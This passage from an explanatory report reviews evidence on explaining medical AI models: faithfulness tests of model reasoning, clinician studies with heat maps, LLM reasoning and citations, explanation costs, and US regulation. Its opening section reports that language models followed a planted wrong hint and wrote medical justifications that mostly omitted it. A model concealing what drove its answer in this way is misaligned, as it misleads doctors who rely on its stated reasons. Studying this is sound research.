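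*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 100 medical exam questions and three models that have since been superseded. The researchers added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% |
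| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% |

The hint clearly caused most of the wrong answers. Claude's explanations mentioned it in about half the cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. A doctor who typed in a mistaken suspicion might therefore receive a medical argument for it, with no sign that the suspicion had led to the answer. The researchers counted mentions by searching automatically for certain phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones.

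Other tests remove a stated reason and check whether the answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) asked six models 150 exam questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. For one question, a model listed a newborn's facial abnormalities and heart defect among its reasons. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the facial abnormalities, but changed when they deleted the heart defect. Overall, only 23.3% of deletions changed the answer. In a comparable test by Afolabi and colleagues, the figure was about 10%.

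These low figures are weaker evidence than the hint experiment. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so deleting one may not change the answer even if the model used them all. A doctor who diagnosed appendicitis from fever, pain and a blood count would probably reach the same diagnosis without the fever. Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21% against 40%). They suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards, but redundant clues could also explain the difference, and the deletion test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

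Researchers also disagree about what counts as unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one paper arguing that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and another arguing that measured faithfulness depends on the method used. A more direct test would compare the written reasoning with what happens inside the model. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that had made this comparison.

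### Reading the network's parts

Some researchers try to work out what a network's components do instead of approximating its behavior, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. A combination of neurons, the smallest computing units in a network, can represent a single concept and is then called a feature. Researchers can test a feature by strengthening or weakening it and checking whether the output changes as expected, and this has worked in language models. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe a medical example from earlier research on MedGemma. That research found that the model's consistency in answering reworded questions depended on one feature, and that further training of the layers around it made the answers more consistent. But the model's attention still did not match the areas of the X-ray that drove its answers. Hatherley and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability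 promising. However, even if developers could label every part of a diagnostic network, they would still have to explain how thousands of parts combined to give one woman a score of 91.

### Is an approximation good enough?

Babic and colleagues object to post hoc explanation in principle. The explanation comes from a second model fitted to the outputs of the first, so the reasons it gives may not be the reasons for the prediction. They say it gives doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works. The explanation could even hamper an investigation after a mistake, because investigators would be studying an imitation of the model that made the mistake. They don't mind researchers using such explanations to find hypotheses to test, but they oppose requiring them for the sale of a medical device.

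The objection describes LIME exactly but is less accurate for some other methods. Grad-CAM uses the network's own activations and gradients, and a counterfactual reports the black box's own output for an altered patient. These explanations leave out most of the computation, but they don't come from a different model. Babic and colleagues themselves recommend letting users request outputs for varied inputs, which would allow a doctor to look for counterfactuals by hand.

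Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are approximations but defend them, noting that human experts' explanations also often fail to match the process behind their judgements, and that scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false. On this view, a doctor needs to be able to predict how the output would change if the patient were different. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which post hoc explanations improved that ability, and a study in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate.

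The comparison with scientific models is imperfect because an engineer who ignores air resistance usually knows roughly how large the resulting error is, whereas a heat map normally comes with no estimate of its error. Hatherley and colleagues also show why the real reason matters, using the example of a manager who turns down a proposal. The manager says there is no money, which is a good reason, but is really worried about losing influence and will still refuse if money becomes available. A doctor with an unfaithful explanation has the same problem, because changing the factor it cites won't change the model's prediction.

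Both sides could agree to test an explanation by whether it correctly predicts what the model will do when the input changes. For the mammogram that scored 91, the developer could replace the patch the map highlighted with normal-looking tissue and run the network again. If the score stayed near 91, the radiologist should ignore the map. If it fell to 38, the patch probably mattered, and the radiologist would know where to look again but not whether the woman had cancer.

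## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

Explanations sometimes improve clinicians' diagnoses, but in many experiments they have made no measurable difference. They also have not reliably protected clinicians from a model's mistakes. In a typical experiment, clinicians diagnose cases without AI, with a model's prediction, and with the prediction plus an explanation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that compared performance with and without explanations. Performance was better with explanations in five, no different in six and worse in two.

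The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. An explanation can change how much clinicians trust the model, how confident they are in their own diagnosis, how often they are right when the model is right, and how often they are right when it is wrong. The last matters most for safety, because hospitals rely on clinicians to catch the model's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes clinicians worse at catching those errors.

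### A biased model and its heat maps

In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps would help clinicians notice a bad model. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes the experiment. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who took part read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

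Each clinician was assigned two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

Without AI, the clinicians' judgements were 73.0% accurate. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps therefore reduced the loss from biased models by about two points, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

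The heat maps failed even though they faithfully showed the model relying on features unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the signs obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model when they saw them. To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to look at it, recognise that the highlighted area is irrelevant, and discount the prediction. Radiologists might have done better, since the participants mostly treated patients on hospital wards and did not specialise in reading X-rays.

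### Trust, confidence and accuracy in reading images

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a more informative kind of explanation. Their model named features that dermatologists look for, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and outlined where it had found them. It diagnosed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if it detected at least two melanoma features. The 116 clinicians examined magnified photographs of melanomas and harmless moles, first without the model, then with its diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation.

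Adding the explanation to the model's diagnosis raised the clinicians' trust in the model by 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12%, but hardly changed their accuracy. They also agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses slightly more often (67.9% of cases, up from 63.0%), although this increase was not statistically significant. The display showed how certain the model was, but the clinicians trusted its uncertain predictions as much as its confident ones.

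A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It used a more accurate version of the model, showed only the model's highest-confidence explanation, and no longer required participants to rate their trust and confidence for every image. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with and without heat maps. The table gives the average accuracy in all three studies.

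| Study | No AI | AI alone | AI plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Neurosurgeons reading brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Only the 2025 study found a statistically significant gain from explanations, of 2.8 percentage points. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so this was about one more correct answer for every two dermatologists. In the two studies that included a round without AI, the prediction helped much more than the explanation did. Explanations came in the last round of all three studies, so practice may account for some of the small gains.

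The most encouraging result for heat maps comes from an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, which Hatherley and colleagues cite in their defence of post hoc explanations. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 points more accurate with heat maps than with the black box alone. They were more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong, which is the pattern Jabbour's team had hoped to see.

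### Explanations written by language models

A language model can argue for a diagnosis in fluent sentences, so its explanations could be more useful than a heat map but also more persuasive when they are wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now an old model. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of output from the model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

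Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Neither the plain diagnosis nor the list significantly improved accuracy over no help.

Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. The advantage persisted when the researchers adjusted for these differences. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, but that also removed many of the cases where help could make a difference.

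The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Where there is a range, the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

| Output from GPT-4 | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |

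Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did resist wrong advice better than those who saw the list, but only about as well as those who saw the plain diagnosis. The reasoning therefore seems mainly to have made them accept right advice more often. They also accepted right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%), which suggests that many did not check it closely.

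*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines citations, which offer evidence for an answer without showing how the model reached it. The system it tests, CORA, searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers a question and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology first answered questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and judged whether the citations supported them, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

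Physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's correct one in 77% of cases if at least one citation seemed to support it, and in 34% if none did. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

These last numbers are small, and the study can't show what would have happened without citations because every physician saw them. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that a citation supported it. Still, the pattern is worrying because the physicians were checking the sources, as careful doctors should, and were misled by doing so.

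### How an explanation can help on average and still do harm

An explanation can raise trust, confidence and average accuracy while making clinicians worse at catching errors, because most models are right more often than they are wrong. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the effect on a clinician's accuracy is

change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

where p is the share of cases in which the model is right, a is the increase in agreement with its right predictions, and b is the increase in agreement with its wrong ones.

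Suppose that a model is right for 800 of 1,000 patients. Without explanations, doctors accept 90% of its right predictions and 40% of its wrong ones. They diagnose 840 patients correctly, 720 by accepting right predictions and 120 by rejecting wrong ones. Explanations raise the acceptance rates to 95% and 55%, so the doctors diagnose 760 + 90 = 850 patients correctly. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but the number of patients misdiagnosed because a doctor accepted a wrong prediction rises from 80 to 110.

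At another hospital, the same model might be right for only 600 of 1,000 patients. If the doctors there respond to explanations in the same way, adding them lowers the number of correct diagnoses from 780 to 750. At these rates, explanations help only where the model is right more than 75% of the time.

If an explanation makes clinicians more willing to accept a model's predictions, and equally so whether the predictions are right or wrong, it raises average accuracy whenever the model is right more than half the time. An improvement in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that clinicians have understood anything about the model, since the explanation may only have made them more likely to agree with it. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. *Which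 explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the danger of unwarranted trust in persuasive explanations the "white box paradox".

Studies that test only correct advice cannot detect this danger, a limitation that *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges in its own experiment. Asking clinicians what they like doesn't detect it either. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis, yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested.

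Explanations can also make clinicians reject good advice. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a cancer that all eight readers had first judged benign. The model correctly classified it as malignant, but seven readers thought its heat map highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis. This was one case that the researchers picked out as controversial, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

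An explanation can help clinicians both accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice only if it looks more convincing when the model is right than when it is wrong. CORA's citations did this to some degree. The system was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated it saw a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. It was therefore sensible for the physicians to consider the citations, but many gave them too much weight.

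The kind of explanation also limits which errors a clinician can find. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of explainable AI for assessing how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions but not how the model had combined them into an overall stage.

Hatherley and colleagues suggest reducing overreliance by making clinicians think before they see the model's answer, for example by requiring them to record their own judgement first. That may help, but it isn't sufficient. The physicians who used CORA had all recorded an answer first, and they still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

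### Can a less accurate model lead to better care?

The philosophers Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue that interpretable models can be preferable even when they are less accurate, because patients benefit from a model only through what clinicians do with it. They were replying to Alex London, who had called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and they say that a blanket preference for accuracy can also harm patients.

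One argument for explanations is algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's output even after seeing it perform well. This is most common among experts, after the algorithm has made even a minor mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque. A very accurate black box would do little good if doctors ignored it. Some pathologists also want a tool only to point out suspicious areas, and seeing why it picked an area may matter more to them than whether it is right every time.

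There is good evidence that clinicians often don't get the full benefit of an accurate model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but not better than the AI alone. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

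These results show that a model's benefit depends on how doctors use it, but they don't show that making models interpretable is the way to improve that use. If doctors lose accuracy by overruling a model that is more accurate than they are, anything that makes them defer to it more would help, including a published record of its accuracy. A hospital that replaced a more accurate model with an interpretable one would also need to gain enough from better use to make up for the lost accuracy. In the experiments above that compared predictions with and without explanations, the gains ranged from less than one point to about seven, so the argument for an interpretable model is most plausible when it is only slightly less accurate.

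None of these experiments compared a less accurate interpretable model with a more accurate black box, which would have tested the argument directly. The 2024 melanoma study came fairly close. Its interpretable model, which based each diagnosis on named features, was about as accurate as an ordinary network (81% against 80%). Clinicians trusted the model more when they saw its reasons, but they did not diagnose significantly better.

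Such experiments may miss the benefit that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard have in mind, though. Participants have to look at the model's output, whereas a hospital doctor can ignore it for months. If explanations keep doctors using a good model, patients could benefit even if a one-hour test shows no difference. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that trust falls quickly after a system makes an error and is hard to restore, and that well-designed explanations may partly compensate. This could help patients if the error was a rare slip, but harm them if it was a sign of a deeper fault.

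### From test cases to hospital wards

Most of this evidence comes from written cases or sets of images, which differ from clinical practice in ways that could make explanations look better or worse. Half of the images in the 2025 melanoma study showed melanomas, whereas most moles that dermatologists see are clearly harmless. Half of the AI predictions that Jabbour's participants saw came from biased models. If errors are much rarer in a hospital, clinicians may stop looking for them. But clinicians who use a model every day might learn where it fails, which is hard to do in six cases.

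Participants in these studies also usually have time to read the explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find very reassuring. A busy doctor may therefore skip the explanation, or take its presence as a sign that the prediction is sound.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used a more realistic set-up. Physicians entered a simulated intensive care unit, examined a mannequin and the patient's data, and told a nurse what fluids and drugs to give for the next hour. All six patients had sepsis, and the AI's advice was safe for some and unsafe for others. A simulation like this reproduces some of the distractions of a ward without putting anyone at risk, but it can't measure outcomes for real patients.

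Field trials could test whether explanations help clinicians make better decisions. The Swedish screening trial MASAI could not show whether the AI's marks helped, because no group saw its scores without them. A further trial could randomly assign clinics to show the score alone or the score with an explanation, then count missed cancers and unnecessary recalls. It would also need to report results separately for cases the model got wrong, because decisions could improve overall even if clinicians caught fewer of the model's errors.

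## What does explaining a model cost, and who pays?

The largest cost of explaining a medical model is probably people's time. A computer can produce most explanations in seconds or minutes, but experts may spend hundreds of hours labelling training examples for some explainable models, and clinicians spend time reading each explanation. Developers pay for design and labelling, and hospitals pay for clinicians' time. Patients are worse off if explaining a model makes it less accurate or delays a better one.

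### Seven kinds of cost

Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven costs of explanation and argue that an explanation is worth requiring only when its total benefit to society exceeds its total cost. The table gives an invented medical example of each cost.

| Cost | Medical example | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A developer builds and tests a heat map for a mammogram network | Developer |
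| Lost accuracy | A hospital chooses an interpretable model that misses more cancers | Patients |
| Records of each decision | A hospital stores every score with the image and software version behind it | Hospital, and patients who lose some privacy |
| Lost trade secrets | A company publishes the inputs of its sepsis model and a rival copies them | Developer |
| Conflict with security and other policies | Clinics learn which diagnoses raise a risk score and record them more often to win extra care for their patients | Patients at other clinics |
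| Less freedom to decide differently later | A hospital has told women that it recalls everyone who scores above 80, and now finds it hard to raise the threshold | Hospital |
| Slower innovation | A better version arrives six months late because its explanations need testing | Patients and developer |

Whoever first pays to explain a model may pass the cost on. For example, a developer can raise its price, which leaves the hospital with less to spend on other care.

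Some of these costs are avoidable. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that an investigator can find out whether a factor affected a decision by changing that factor and running the model again, without seeing the code. A company could therefore answer many questions about its sepsis model without revealing its trade secrets.

*Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) lists record storage among the biggest costs of explaining individual decisions. That cost may be smaller in medicine, because hospitals already keep the images and patient records that a model uses. They would mainly need to add the score, the threshold and the software version, while the developer would need to keep old versions working. But keeping more data for longer can conflict with privacy laws, which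 generally require organisations to delete personal data as soon as they can.

The seven costs do not include the time clinicians spend on explanations, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues do consider. They note that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. Newly qualified doctors therefore have to explain their decisions to senior ones, while experienced doctors, who make fewer errors and whose time is worth more, usually don't.

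### Computing time

Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the facts about a patient, can take a great deal of computation to calculate exactly, because n facts give 2ⁿ combinations to test. With 30 facts, there are more than a billion combinations. At a thousandth of a second each, explaining one prediction would take more than 12 days.

Software therefore usually tests only a sample. By default, the general-purpose method in the SHAP software tests 2n + 2,048 combinations. That is 2,108 for 30 factors, or about two seconds of work at the same speed. (Filling in the missing factors from 100 other patients instead of one typical patient would multiply the time by 100.)

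*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a shortcut, TreeSHAP, that calculates exact Shapley values for combinations of decision trees. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves (end points) per tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, that product is 400,000, far below a billion.

Neural networks have no such general shortcut, but *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits on each factor's contribution. The method takes combinations of factors in large groups and proves how much a factor could contribute across each group. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 factors, the standard exact method ran out of memory. The new method typically narrowed each value to within 10% of the network's output in 49 seconds and to within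 1% in 322 seconds, but it did not reach exact values within the ten-minute limit.

Sampling is faster, but a single run doesn't show how far off its estimates are. Boetius and colleagues measured this by repeating one sampling method 100 times with the largest samples that fit in memory, which took two to six minutes per dataset. A hospital that wants to know how precise an explanation is will have to pay for more computing, though still not much.

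Written reasoning from a language model is also cheap to produce. *Intelligent Documentation in Medical Education* (2026) used an older commercial model to identify procedures in radiology reports. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the cost from 3.2 to 4.3 cents per report, which would add about $1,100 per 100,000 reports. Paying a doctor to check whether the reasoning was sound would cost far more.

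### Experts' time

A model that explains its output in medical terms needs examples that experts have labelled with those terms. For *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists recorded 7 to 12 minutes of spoken reasoning per case. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take 117 to 200 hours, not counting the time to correct the transcripts.

Simpler labels take less time. *On the construction of a large-scale database of AI-assisted annotating lung ventilation-perfusion* reports about 82.5 hours of expert work to outline abnormal areas in 1,500 lung scans. That figure understates the effort, because the project recruited eight trainee specialists and lost five whose labels were unsatisfactory or who had no time to continue. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that studies rarely report labelling time per image and almost never report the total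 cost, so it's hard to tell whether these projects are typical.

AI is making some labelling much cheaper. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* estimates that people would need 63 to 126 hours to label 4,200 radiology reports by hand. With GPT-5.3 Chat, the same job would cost about $76 and take 6 to 12 hours of work on the instructions. For scans, the interactive tool in *IMVS* (2026) let people outline structures 14.4 times faster than by copying and editing the previous outline.

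Labels for the findings in an image are harder to automate. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), general-purpose models that received no training on the task recognised findings in cancer images no better than chance. A specially designed model did better and reduced the need for expert labels, though it still required some. With only 10% of cases labelled, it recognised the features of breast masses with an average AUC of 0.741, compared with 0.619 for a standard concept bottleneck model.

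Labelling is a one-time cost for the developer, but the hospital pays for reading time with every scan. One extra minute on each of 100,000 scans is about 1,667 hours, close to a year's work for a full-time radiologist. At about £44 an hour, based on the average British consultant's salary in *Reporting radiographers and their role in thoracic CT service improvement*, that time would cost about £73,000.

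The cost appears higher based on US figures. *Evolution of universal review and disclosure of MRI reports to research participants* describes reviews that cost about $23 each and took less than five minutes on average. The radiologist's labour made up 70% of that cost, which is at least $3.20 a minute, or more than $320,000 for 100,000 minutes. Both the US and British figures are several years old, and the British figures cover only salary.

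Where radiologists are scarce, the lost time may matter more than the money. In the German screening study, an extra minute would have made the median reading of a highly suspicious examination about 60% longer. Recording the reasons also takes time. *Co-Annotator* (2026) reports that writing down findings already takes a large share of the time readers spend on each eye scan.

A hospital could save most of this time by explaining only the scans that the model flags. If the model flags 560 of every 10,000 women, as at the first hospital in the earlier example, one minute per flag comes to 93 hours for 100,000 scans. But the radiologist would get no explanation for the cancers the model missed.

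### When is an explanation worth demanding?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society generally expects an explanation when three conditions hold. First, the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker. Second, knowing about an error would allow someone to compensate the victim or decide differently next time. Third, there is some reason to suspect an error, such as unreliable inputs, a surprising result, or a decision-maker who might profit from a bad decision. These conditions are a matter of degree, so a very serious injury can justify an explanation even with little sign of a mistake.

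The mammogram that scored 91 meets all three conditions. The score affects the patient, the radiologist can still order another scan, and the result is surprising because the image looks normal. There is less reason to ask for an explanation when a normal-looking image gets a low score.

But the condition that someone suspect an error fails when a model's mistakes look reasonable. The US program that used cost as a stand-in for need gave Black patients scores that each seemed sensible. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that some errors and discrimination show up only in statistics about many decisions. But those statistics can't show who was to blame for a particular decision.

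A simple formula can help to compare costs and benefits. As an illustration, a hospital might explain each case if

e × g × H > c

where e is the chance that the model is wrong and H is the harm from one missed error, in money. The net gain g is the share of the model's errors that doctors catch only because of the explanation, minus any new mistakes that the explanation causes. The cost of explaining one case is c.

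Suppose the model is wrong in 2% of cases, explanations help doctors catch a net 5% of its errors, and each missed error does $20,000 of harm. The expected benefit of an explanation is 0.02 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $20 per case. If an explanation costs $4, mostly for a minute of the radiologist's time, it is worth providing. Over 100,000 cases, the hospital would spend $400,000 to catch 100 more errors and prevent $2 million of harm. The next table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

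| Situation | Chance of error | Net gain in errors caught | Benefit per case | Worth $4 per case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations help | 2% | 5% | $20 | Yes |
| The model is rarely wrong | 0.2% | 5% | $2 | No |
| Explanations mislead | 2% | −2% | −$8 | No |
| A general account already catches 90 of the 100 errors | 2% | 0.5% | $2 | No |

If explanations mislead doctors, the hospital pays $400,000 and misses 40 more errors, which do another $800,000 of harm.

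The general account might be a $50,000 study showing that the model often fails on women with breast implants, so that radiologists know to check those cases themselves. Spread over 100,000 cases, the study costs 50 cents per case. If it helps them catch 90 of the 100 errors, explaining every case as well would cost another $400,000 but prevent only $200,000 of further harm. But for a hospital with 5,000 cases, the study would cost $10 per case, more than explaining each one. It would make more sense for the developer to pay for one study and share the results with every hospital.

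The net gain is the hardest number to find. With the other numbers from the first row, explanations are worth their cost if they help doctors catch just one more error in every hundred. Experiments so far are too imprecise to show whether they do. In Sarah Jabbour's study, for instance, the small benefit of heat maps with biased models could have been due to chance.

The formula also assigns a dollar value to harm to patients, which people will dispute, and leaves out any value that patients place on knowing the reasons for a decision. The hospital pays the $4 while patients receive most of the $20, so a hospital that looked only at its own budget might not explain cases even when the benefit was much larger than the cost.

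### How fines and audits affect a company's choice

Companies also weigh their own costs against their own benefits. Apart from official US estimates for health software, few figures show what an explanation requirement costs them, but Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured the cost in marketing. Zhang used data from an experiment in which a retailer mailed a $10 discount to randomly chosen households, and compared the most profitable black-box method of choosing customers with the most profitable rule that fits in one sentence. The one-sentence rule earned 23 cents (7.5%) less profit per customer than the black-box method.

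For a company with 10 million customers, that would be $2.3 million a month. If the fine for breaking an explanation rule were $20 million and the company had a 10% chance of receiving it, the expected fine would be $2 million. The company might therefore choose to break the rule. A less accurate medical model would harm patients as well as losing the company money, so little about medicine can be inferred from the 7.5% figure. But a developer of medical models could weigh the cost of complying against the expected fine in the same way.

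Audits make the choice more complicated. Lambin and Raizonville (2025), in *From Black Box to Glass Box*, use an economic model to study a company that decides how explainable to make its software, knowing that a regulator might audit it. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, an earlier version of the paper, write the company's total cost as

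C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

Here x is how explainable the software is, and C(x) is the cost of making it that explainable. Ψ(x, p) is the cost of achieving a probability p that the software complies with the rules. Explainability lowers this cost because the company can find its own faults more easily. The last term is the expected fine, where m is the chance of an audit, η(x) is the chance that an audit finds a violation, and F is the fine.

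Suppose a diagnostic product has a 20% chance of breaking a rule against discrimination, the regulator audits half of all products and finds 40% of the violations in them, and the fine is $10 million. The expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $10 million = $400,000. If explainability helps the company reduce the chance of a violation to 15%, the expected fine falls to $300,000. But if it also helps the regulator find 80% of violations in the products it audits, the expected fine rises to $600,000. The product is now less likely to break the rule, but the company expects to pay $200,000 more in fines. Unless explainability saves it at least that much elsewhere, the company will prefer to keep the model opaque.

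Requiring companies to disclose how explainable their products are can encourage or discourage explainability. A regulator might audit explainable products less often because their makers are more likely to have complied. Or it might audit them more often because it is more likely to find any violation, which Lambin and Raizonville call "regulatory opportunism". Where this is a serious risk, they suggest setting a minimum standard of explainability, or even having no audits, although a minimum standard requires some way to measure explainability.

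These results are theoretical and assume that the regulator must prove a violation. Lambin and Raizonville note that companies would have much stronger reasons to invest in explainability if they had to prove their own compliance. That is closer to the position of a medical company that must show a regulator its product is safe before selling it.

Another economic model, in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), is more favourable to audits. In it, more independent auditing reduces harm and raises total welfare when companies are doing too little to prevent harm. The model treats documentation the company controls separately from evaluation by a regulator. This matters for explanations because a company can usually pick the most flattering explanation method.

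### What opacity costs

Leaving a model opaque has a drawback too, because developers find it harder to check and repair a model when they can't see what it relies on. This is why the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s rejected their most accurate networks. Beaudouin and colleagues add that developers who understand which inputs a network handles badly can build a "safety cage", which detects unfamiliar cases and passes them to a procedure that doesn't use the network. A hospital could use one to send unusual scans straight to a radiologist.

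Opaque models can also lead to legal costs. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis after a patient sues, but software keeps no record of a decision unless someone designed it to. US courts can draw conclusions against a party that should have been able to supply missing information, and can impose liability for unreasonable record-keeping. Under strict liability, however, a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a badly designed product regardless of how the product made its decisions. An explanation would not protect the manufacturer from such a claim, although it might help prevent future ones.

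People may also refuse to use a model they don't understand. Beaudouin and colleagues report that banks cite explainability as one reason for not introducing more accurate systems to detect criminal money. They attribute the undetected crime to the requirement for explanations, but the opacity of the systems could equally be the cause. Relaxing the rules would solve the problem if banks hesitate because they fear regulators, but it would change little if their own staff won't rely on an opaque system. A hospital might turn down an accurate diagnostic model for either reason.

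Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* and found some support for the view that staff matter. They concluded that how easy an AI tool is to understand affects whether people trust it, use it and can defend its results. Cost and speed mainly determined what was practical. But the interviewees considered accuracy and legal compliance essential, and saw a system that lacked either as a liability, however transparent it was.

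## How do US health regulators weigh opacity against the burden of explanation?

US health regulators allow opaque models, but two agencies treat explanation differently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, exempts some software if doctors can check the basis of its advice, and asks the makers of other software to show that it works. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies software for patient records, began requiring a general explanation of predictive tools in January 2025. It will drop the requirement on December 28, 2026, because it considers the work a burden on developers and has seen no evidence that patients benefited.

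### Software that a doctor can check

Congress created the FDA's exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance updated in January, explains how the agency interprets the law's criteria. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline, and give its advice to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for that advice, so that the professional is not meant to rely mainly on the software.

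A program that suggests a chest X-ray for a patient with a cough could qualify by showing the guideline it followed and the temperature, breathing rate and age it took from the record. The doctor can compare all of these with the patient. Since 2022 the FDA has also advised developers to describe in plain language how their software works, what data they used and how well it did in testing, and to point out missing information about the patient. Most of this explains the software in general, so the developer of a neural network that combines thousands of entries from a record could provide it too. But that developer could hardly claim that a doctor can check how the network reached its advice.

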